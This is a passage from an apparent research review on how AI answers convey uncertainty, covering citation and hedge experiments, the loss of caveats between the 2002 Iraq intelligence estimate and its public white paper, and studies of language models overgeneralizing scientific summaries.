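Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence is thin. Citations added 0.39 points to trust, but random ones added 0.27 less, for a net gain of 0.13. That gain is not much larger than the standard error of either estimate (0.09), and the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

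A larger experiment also found that links increased trust, though by less. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The wording of each answer was the same for everyone. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Making some of the references invalid changed trust by only 0.02 points, which could be chance.

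The invalid version was a mild test, however, because the researchers replaced only one reference in each of seven answers. They left the other two unchanged because those already contained invented references. Readers didn't react to one bad link, perhaps because few opened it, but this doesn't show that they would trust an answer whose links were all bad.

Both experiments measured how much people trusted answers, not how well they told true answers from false ones.

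### Whether an expression of doubt helps

Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims that other online sources contradicted. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and they conclude that it reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low.

Participants saw either both green and orange or only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange. If the two versions appeared equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and both colors together had almost no effect. Readers who saw both may have trusted the green statements more and the orange ones less, which is what a designer would want, or they may have ignored the colors. The experiment can't show which happened because participants rated each answer as a whole. It also had no version with only green.

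People may be more likely to check an answer when the model expresses doubt in words. In their 2025 pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park put "I'm not sure" in front of some quiz answers. Participants opened the source for 70% of these answers and for 30% of the others. After opening the source, they adopted 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated.

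This is only a hint, since the study had six participants. The reported rates are also hard to reconcile. They imply that when participants didn't open the source, they adopted nearly all the answers with unrelated sources but only about 62% of those with matching sources, even though they couldn't have known which was which. Half the answers were wrong whatever the source, so rejecting an answer with an unrelated source sometimes meant rejecting a correct one.

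More checking doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of conversational search, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. Yet they agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong. Participants said they looked for agreement between sources, but some used the chatbot itself to verify answers. If a reader checks a chatbot's answer against the page it came from, agreement between the two adds no evidence.

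## Caveats lost between a report and its summary

A search agent that passes on an answer without the doubt behind it is in effect writing a very short summary. People who condense reports also lose doubt, and can do so in two ways. Suppose a paper includes the sentence "In this trial, the drug may have lowered blood pressure in adults over 60." Shortening this to "In this trial, the drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60" drops the hedge. If the summary is instead "The drug may lower blood pressure", it keeps a hedge but widens the claim to people of any age. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has separate questions for these errors, one about missing words such as "may" and another about findings that a summary credits to a broader consensus.

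### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

On October 1, 2002, while Congress was debating military action against Iraq, US intelligence agencies approved a classified estimate of the country's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Three days later, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two documents. The committee judged their wording against the intelligence analysts had before the war, not against what inspectors found afterwards.

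Both documents open with "key judgments", a list of the main conclusions. The table shows how some of them changed.

| Classified estimate | Public white paper | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "We judge that all key aspects" of the biological weapons program are active | "All key aspects" are active | Hedge dropped |
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named chemical agents | It has begun producing chemical agents, "probably including" those four | Hedge moved |
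| "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents | Iraq "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" | Note on weak evidence dropped |
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" | Limit of US knowledge turned into a fact about Iraq |
| Iraq is developing a drone aircraft "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents"; the Air Force disagrees | "Most analysts" believe this is probably the drone's purpose | Dissent dropped |
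| Iraq could deliver biological agents by bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" | Claim widened |

The white paper kept "probably" in its sentence on chemical stocks, so readers still learned the likelihood. But it omitted how little evidence the agencies had, so readers no longer learned how uncertain that judgment was. Someone checking only for missing words like "probably" would have missed this omission. In the sentence on production, the hedge moved from whether Iraq was making chemical weapons to which ones it was making.

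The declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) show that the classified text also contained the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs". The closest statement in the white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), was in its later discussion, which described such information as "yet to be uncovered", implying that there was something to uncover.

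The phrase added about the US homeland included the hedge "potentially" but left out a condition in the classified estimate. In that estimate, analysts expected such attacks if Iraq's rulers feared for their survival, or possibly for revenge, and expressed low confidence about whether the rulers would attempt them at all. A committee aide told the Los Angeles Times that the officials responsible for the estimate did not know who had added the phrase (*Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*).

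Readers of the white paper also couldn't tell which agencies disagreed. Iraq had tried to buy aluminum tubes, and most agencies thought it wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The classified estimate identified the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, as a dissenter. The white paper attributed the centrifuge explanation to "most intelligence specialists" and the alternative to "some". The four agencies that analyzed intelligence from all sources were evenly split, and the estimate's majority included two agencies that mainly collect intelligence. The white paper also left out the State Department's separate view on when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon.

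The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public". Its vice chairman said the changes all made the danger sound greater. Nearly all of them did, but "probably including" and "most analysts believe" each added a little doubt.

The official in charge of the white paper told the committee he had instructed the drafters to avoid "we" because he didn't know which agency, if any, would appear as the author. He called the change purely stylistic and thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below was an assessment. But the drafters could have removed the pronoun and kept the hedges. A white paper from 1998 used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests".

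Others suspect a political motive, but the committee found no evidence that political pressure caused the exaggerations in the classified estimate. Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, before Congress insisted on the estimate that the paper supposedly summarized. That weakens the description of the white paper as a simple summary, but the drafters took its key judgments from the estimate, so the comparison of the sentences is still valid.

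Restoring every caveat would not have made the white paper reliable, because the classified estimate was also overstated. The sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" appears in both documents without a hedge of its own. The committee found that analysts had too little information to say this with certainty. A CIA analyst said that the body of the estimate contained caveats that this key judgment lacked, and a State Department analyst noted that many readers never read past the key judgments. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* shows that the estimate even listed Iraq's possession of these weapons among its high-confidence judgments. Doubt was therefore lost at each stage, from the raw intelligence to the estimate, from the estimate's body to its key judgments, and from the key judgments to the public version.

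### Language-model summaries of scientific papers

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether language models make claims broader when they summarize science. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, with 4,300 of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 600 of 100 full medical articles.

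The researchers coded a text as "generalized" if it contained at least one of three kinds of statement about the results:

- a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "75%", as in "parental warmth is protective"
- any other result in the present tense, since "the drug reduced pain" describes a trial and "the drug reduces pain" goes beyond it
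- a recommendation, such as "doctors should offer this therapy"

All other texts counted as "restricted". Two experts did the coding, and a third, who didn't know which texts came from models, checked 100 texts and largely agreed with them.

The most common change was to turn a result about particular participants into a generic claim. One paper reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at two specified doses and without affecting their body mass index. The summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

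The researchers also counted milder changes. When the chatbot DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, they listed this as a change to a generic claim, although the summary still limited the result to adults with obesity.

The results depend more on tense than the three categories suggest. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and most recommendations are too. For the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened the source equals the number that changed from past to present tense under every prompt. A summary could therefore leave out "adults with obesity" and not be counted as broadening the source, as long as it stayed in the past tense.

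Tense and generic wording affect how widely people apply a result. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Each was written as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. Laypeople thought the generics applied to more people, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still. A scientist who writes "statins reduce" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands. The models' ratings may help explain why generics are common in their summaries, but how a model rates a sentence is only indirect evidence of how it writes.

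The comparison with human writers used the 100 full articles, for which *NEJM Journal Watch* had already published summaries by medical experts. The experts' summaries were not clearly more general than the articles. The odds that a model's summary was generalized were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. The difference in rates would be smaller than that ratio. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalized, for example, 68% of the models' would be, a little over twice the experts' rate.

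The experts were writing for doctors, so university press officers might have done worse. The comparison also covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not Anthropic's Claude models, which did comparatively well on abstracts.

### Effects of model, prompt and temperature

All ten models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee prompted the models with a simple request, a request to work step by step, and a request not to introduce inaccuracies. Of the abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion, and the table shows how many more of the summaries contained one.

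| Model | Simple | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
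| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The first four models are the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to generalize more, and the results for the two LLaMA models strongly support this. But with the simple request, ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek both did better than GPT-4 Turbo. They suspect that preference training rewards broad claims as well as confident ones. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

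The Claude models had the lowest figures overall, and the researchers recommend them for summarizing science, but the figures rose with each version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed 2, a split that chance would rarely produce. ChatGPT-4.5's result was almost the same, yet the researchers counted only ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly more general than the abstracts. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 the researchers had set for this analysis.

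Asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized summary. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to trying not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. The effect varied by model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with this request.

Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalized summary by 76%. A model that generalized half the time at 0.7 would do so about 19% of the time at 0.

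### Certainty in sentences rewritten by newer models

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models drop or add hedges. Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each original with its rewrite, without being told which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were, though people often disagreed with each other.

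The table shows the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed in either direction.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
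| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One radiology report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 8B stated it as the cause. Certainty changed most often in the news versions, partly because Claude and Gemini copied the style of science journalism, with verbs such as "discovered". Four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying radiology reports for patients than when paraphrasing them, so plain language was not in itself the problem.

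Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, had the highest average here and also did worst in the earlier test. Claude 4.5 Haiku came only third of the five, so a designer can't assume that the Claude models' advantage extends to every version or every kind of overstatement. All five models were small or already superseded by late 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

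The two studies give conflicting advice on temperature settings. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0, at which the model always chooses the most probable next word, changed certainty more often, mainly by increasing it. They also found that instructions in the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A low temperature may help preserve the past tense but still remove hedges, so developers need to test for both effects.

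Errors can also build up when a model rewrites its own output, much as they did between the raw intelligence on Iraq and the white paper. Claude 4.5 Haiku made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

### Medical videos shortened for another model

Sometimes another language model reads the summary. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had one model judge 74 long Japanese medical videos from either the full transcripts or shortened versions. Of these videos, 64 contained false or misleading information.

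| What the model read | False videos judged real (of 64) | Real videos judged false (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| Summary | 32 | 2 |
| Retrieved passages | 14 | 3 |
| Extracted medical sentences | 9 | 4 |

The researchers counted two kinds of hedges. In the summaries, conversational hedges, such as "maybe" and "I wonder", fell by roughly 40 per 1,000 words, to 9. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", rose, but only to 5. The summaries therefore contained far fewer hedges overall, and the hedges they did contain sounded more like an expert's.

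Words expressing certainty also became rarer in the summaries, so a more certain tone may not explain the model's errors. The summaries also had fewer emotional words and a higher share of technical and institutional terms, which may have made false videos seem more authoritative. The extracted sentences kept their hedges almost unchanged but still led to more missed false videos than the full transcripts did. In a check of eight videos, the extraction missed 77% of the relevant sentences.

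Wake and colleagues conclude that full transcripts worked best, but the model called almost everything false when it read them, including six of the ten real videos. The average of its success rates on false and real videos was 69% with full transcripts, 65% with summaries, 74% with retrieved passages and 73% with extracted sentences. Part of the difference therefore arises because the model answered "real" more often for both kinds of video when it read a shortened version. Ten real videos are also too few to rank the methods. The summaries came from Qwen2 7B, a small model from 2024.

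### When a shorter text can leave a qualification out

Every summary omits something, and some hedges carry little information, such as "kind of" in speech, which is often only filler. The evidence may also support a broader claim than the source makes. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether claims went beyond the source, not whether they were warranted. They argue that broadening a claim is still a fault when the user asked only for a summary. This is reasonable, because the user can't see that the model has added a judgment that wasn't in the source.

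A summary can omit a qualification if its intended readers would believe and do the same things without it. A newspaper reader doesn't need the doses in the dulaglutide trial, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug for years needs to know that the trial measured results over 26 weeks. When the readers are unknown, a model's summary should keep the caveats about who took part, for how long, and what the comparison was.

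A single hedge at the top is enough only if it applies equally to every sentence. The official defended the heading "key judgments" as such a hedge, but the agencies' confidence in those judgments ranged from high to low, so readers couldn't tell from the heading which ones to doubt. Similarly, an operator can't tell which alerts to check if every one is labeled "probably a drone".

The need for secrecy can also justify leaving out a caveat. Officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they don't reveal disagreements between agencies in public documents. In this case, they said, doing so could have shown Iraq that a rocket program was a believable cover story for the aluminum tubes. But the white paper revealed much of this by saying that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It could have added that the agencies analyzing all the evidence were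 evenly split, without naming any of them.

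## What readers infer from fluent answers and from hedged ones

A caveat helps only if it changes what readers believe. When a chatbot explains an answer on a subject readers don't know, they have little to judge it by except how sure it sounds, how long it is and whether it admits any doubt. Several experiments have tested whether such cues help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge that only made people trust every answer less would not help them do this.

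### Judging an answer by its explanation

Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured both effects in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. A third model, GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4o), gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. Each of 301 US adults saw 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's internal confidence.

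The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) and that of the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUROC. The table gives ECE and AUROC for the models' internal confidence, for readers of the models' default explanations, and for readers of explanations worded to match that confidence.

| Model | ECE: internal | ECE: default text | ECE: matched text | AUROC: internal | AUROC: default text | AUROC: matched text |
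|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, but only 0.02 for the third model, which was tested on trivia questions. The discrimination gap was 0.14 to 0.19 across all three models. Readers' AUROC was about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

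The discrimination gap is the stronger finding. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were poorly calibrated mainly because they were overconfident, and the choice of questions may have made them seem more so. The researchers chose questions to cover all levels of internal confidence as evenly as they could, so they included more hard questions than a random sample would. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the selected questions. A reader who expected 85% accuracy, which was right for the larger sample, would have seemed 22 points overconfident on the selected questions. But the selection doesn't explain why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

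The default explanations also gave readers little reason to doubt the answers. The prompt included the model's answer and a request to explain it, so the explanation would support the answer in much the same way whether the model's internal confidence was 0.46 or 0.95.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

Of the 301 participants, 179 saw explanations that the models had written in nine styles. The prompt told the model to say that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give long reasons, short reasons or none. GPT-3.5's explanations had a median length of 115 words with long reasons, 34 with short reasons and about 9 with none.

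Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in bare statements. The extra words didn't help them spot mistakes, since their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality.

The hedges also strongly affected readers' confidence. With all three models, it was lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure". The researchers had assigned the hedges without regard to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, they kept only the ratings where the hedge happened to fit the internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" from 0.65 to 0.75, and "sure" above 0.75.

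Besides lowering readers' trust, the matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap and improved their calibration. On the trivia questions, readers became better calibrated than the model's internal confidence, which was somewhat too low.

The gains in the table are probably too large, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUROC was 0.65 and their ECE was 0.20, a little over half of the improvement in the table. But no participant had used an assistant whose hedges were reliable, and people who learned over time that they could rely on "not sure" might respond to it more.

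The prompts changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure in few words, it gave a confused reason for doubt and then named a different answer as correct, so readers of such a text were responding to a contradiction as well as a hedge. A further experiment with 81 people largely avoided this problem because the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, usually keeping the reasoning. With matched wording, readers' AUROC was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

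Matched wording improved participants' judgments about the model but didn't make their own answers more accurate. Readers can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which answer is right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

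### Confidence labels for everyday users

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are several generations old, and most participants had no special knowledge of the topics. Even participants who thought they knew a topic well were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers (AUROC of 0.60, against 0.58 for the others).

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent experiment, found weaker effects. The 5,151 participants, all regular users of AI, each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or no indicator. The indicators slightly affected how accurate the answer seemed and how much participants trusted the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were skeptical of the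 medical answers regardless of the indicator.

The experiment measured changes in trust but could not show that the indicators helped readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. High and low confidence appeared with both correct and incorrect answers, so a reader who followed the label would have gained nothing on average. The effect may also have been small because each person saw only one answer. Participants in the earlier experiments saw "I am sure" and "I am not sure" on dozens of questions and could compare them.

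People also disagreed about what a confidence score means. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings within one interview. "About 85 of 100 answers with this score are correct" is therefore clearer than "85% confidence", provided the developer's tests show that it is true.

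### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments had only their own knowledge and the model's text. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) let participants consult any source. They asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to answer with a single web search. Three groups also saw answers with links from an AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. The AI answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly.

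One of these groups saw no hedges. In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". In the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was the same for everyone, so the comparison isolates the effect of the opening words. Hedges appeared at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

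The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates. For the group without AI, "same answer as the AI" shows how often people reached that answer by themselves.

| | No hedge | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Correct, all questions | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
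| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, while their accuracy on questions it got right stayed the same. The hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. But overall use of sources didn't differ clearly between the three groups with AI, so the evidence for this explanation is incomplete.

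It is uncertain whether first-person doubt works better than impersonal doubt, though the results are often taken to mean that it does. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant for first-person hedges and not for impersonal ones, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. The groups clearly differed only in how much people wanted to use the system, which was lower in the first-person group.

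Impersonal hedges seem to have made people more careful only with the answers that contained them, while first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") seem to have made them more careful with all the system's answers. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the impersonal group were right 33% of the time, the same as people who never saw a hedge. When it was wrong and hedged, they were right 48% of the time. In the first-person group, the figures were 44% without a hedge and 52% with one.

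Participants' explanations fit this reading. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting sources or a hard question. If a system's hedges are well calibrated, impersonal wording may be better because it leads readers to doubt particular answers. However, the analysis of these explanations was exploratory, and nobody has tested the two wordings with well-calibrated hedges.

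The group without AI did best overall, because the AI was wrong on half the questions. A more accurate assistant would help people more, and would also make fewer mistakes that hedging could help them catch.

### Marking the whole answer or its parts

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which claim is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three displays that differ in how precisely they locate the doubt. Everyone read the same GPT-4o mini answers to eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, again with four right and four wrong. The 192 participants, nearly all of whom had a degree, could open links and search the web.

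One group saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A third saw individual words highlighted in red, with a darker red for words the model had given a lower probability. The last group saw no marks.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
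|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No display improved accuracy or discrimination. The red words raised agreement by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong, so they increased trust instead of lowering it. Most words had no color, and readers may have taken those words to be reliable. The overall increase was only just significant, and with 48 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from any display.

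The bar and the diagram made people less sure of their own final answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence was 4.25 with no marks, 4.09 with the bar and 3.96 with the diagram. Their confidence in the AI's answers hardly changed. People were no more accurate with the bar, so it had no measured benefit to offset the drop in confidence.

People who saw the diagram also checked less. They searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without marks. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that the diagram may have replaced outside checking, which would be dangerous if the model's reasoning were wrong. But the diagram may also have helped people decide where to look. Those who saw it searched for 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and only 16% of those it got right, and nearly all the difference in searching between the groups was on questions the AI got right.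 Even so, people with the diagram corrected no more of the AI's mistakes than people without it.

The experiment compares three designs that differ in more than their level of detail, so it can't isolate the effect of detail. The bar and the diagram used the model's self-reported percentages, while the red shading used token probabilities. A diagram of arguments also gives readers more to think about than a bar does. The researchers make the fair defense that each level of detail needs its own method in practice.

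The quality of the scores also matters, and the researchers deliberately used uncorrected scores to represent current systems. The shading may mark an unusual word red in a true statement and leave a false statement unmarked if its wording is common. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

Other kinds of highlighting raise the same problem. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in a question that their answers relied on. The highlights helped people with limited time recognize right answers, but also tended to convince people that wrong answers were right. They seem to have raised trust without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) suggests, based on users who thought aloud as they worked,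 that showing how a model had reached its result may have made them examine that result less.

Factuality scores can lower trust when they point to real mistakes. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred a design that colored every phrase by its factuality score. Those who had first rated an answer as accurate, though it contained several errors, trusted the model less after seeing the scores. However, the researchers wrote both the answer and its scores by hand. The result shows that people respond to accurate scores, but not that a real system can produce them or that readers would then judge new answers better.

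### Visual marks for intelligence summaries

Intelligence analysts face a related problem when a language model condenses hours of transcripts into a paragraph. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration* (Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, in the design journal Visible Language, 2025) describes a year of work, funded by the US Department of Defense, on marks for doubtful passages in such summaries. The designers worked with language analysts, computer scientists and psychologists, and reduced about 150 sketches to eight designs.

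The eight designs strike the text through, fade it, cover it with television static, fill its background, put a pattern behind it, blur it, underline it with a zigzag, or change the thickness of the letters. Each can show several degrees of doubt. The team wanted a mark that readers would feel at a glance, that made sense on reflection, and that a web browser could display without making the text illegible.

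Conveying doubt at a glance conflicts with keeping the text readable. Blurring, static and heavy strikethrough immediately convey doubt, but they make the most doubtful passages, which an analyst most needs to read, almost unreadable until the reader moves the mouse over them. Zigzag lines and thicker letters leave the text clear, but the designers thought readers might not sense the doubt from them.

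The team also classified the errors a summary can contain, which helps an analyst decide what to check more than a score would. These include misread terms, pronouns linked to the wrong person, gaps filled with assumptions, jokes or lies treated as fact, and claims that none of the sources supports. In an invented example, a recording mentions the secretary of a fictional country and then becomes inaudible for more than five minutes. When it resumes, someone says that "he plans to make an ultimatum". A summary that says the secretary plans to make the ultimatum relies on a guess about who "he" is. Marking that phrase in the summary would direct the analyst back to the gap in the recording.

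The classification covers only doubt that the summary adds. If a source is weak and the summary reports it accurately, the passage gets no mark. An interface for sensor data would therefore need a separate mark for weak evidence, based on the upstream confidence.

Armstrong and colleagues based their choice on design criteria and informal feedback. They suggest experiments to select a single standard mark, but report no test of how accurately people read the marked summaries. It is therefore unknown whether any of the eight marks would help analysts tell reliable information from unreliable information or only lower their trust.

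### When a hedge does more harm than good

Hedges can make people reject correct answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw impersonal hedges were right on 95% of the questions that the AI answered correctly without a hedge, and on 83% of those it answered correctly with one. The hedges thus lowered accuracy by 12 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15 when the AI was wrong. By these figures, impersonal hedges improve accuracy on average only if more than about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. For first-person hedges, which reduced accuracy less when the AI was right, the threshold is roughly 30%. These estimates are rough and come from one set of eight questions, but they show why hedging most answers of a fairly accurate assistant could make its users less accurate. Warren and colleagues also cite work in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer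 reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

The loss may be acceptable when a mistake could have serious consequences. Checking a correct drug dose takes a doctor a minute, but following a wrong one may harm a patient. The break-even points above are based on equal weights for both errors, so they are too high for such cases.

A hedge that doesn't track accuracy can also mislead people, because they respond to it anyway. In the multiple-choice experiments, "I am sure" raised readers' confidence even though the researchers had assigned the phrase without regard to accuracy. Training models to hedge faithfully therefore matters, and developers shouldn't add confident or doubtful phrases only to set a tone. A few participants in the medical experiment thought the AI hedged to avoid responsibility or to seem more human.

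Developers also have an incentive to hedge too much. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable. They said high confidence in a wrong answer would seriously damage their trust, and one said it would probably make them stop using AI. A company that wanted only to avoid such reactions would attach a warning to every answer.

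Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it hedges 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 12 of its 80 right ones, a reader who checks every hedged answer finds 12 mistakes in 24 checks. If it instead hedges 60% of right and wrong answers alike, the reader needs 60 checks to find 12 mistakes. Most people would probably stop checking long before that and start ignoring the hedges, but none of these experiments ran long enough to show whether this happens.

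Designers have proposed showing fewer marks. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a critique of chat interfaces for data analysis, argues that a confidence level on every element would overload users, so marks should appear only when confidence passes a set threshold. *U-Lens* (2026), a design for long answers, ranks the uncertain passages and lets readers set the threshold. Under either proposal, readers may still treat unmarked text as verified. In the example, the assistant with the better hedges still leaves 8 of its 20 mistakes unmarked, and a reader who checks only the hedged answers will miss all 8.

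## The same data shown as a graph, as text and in conversation

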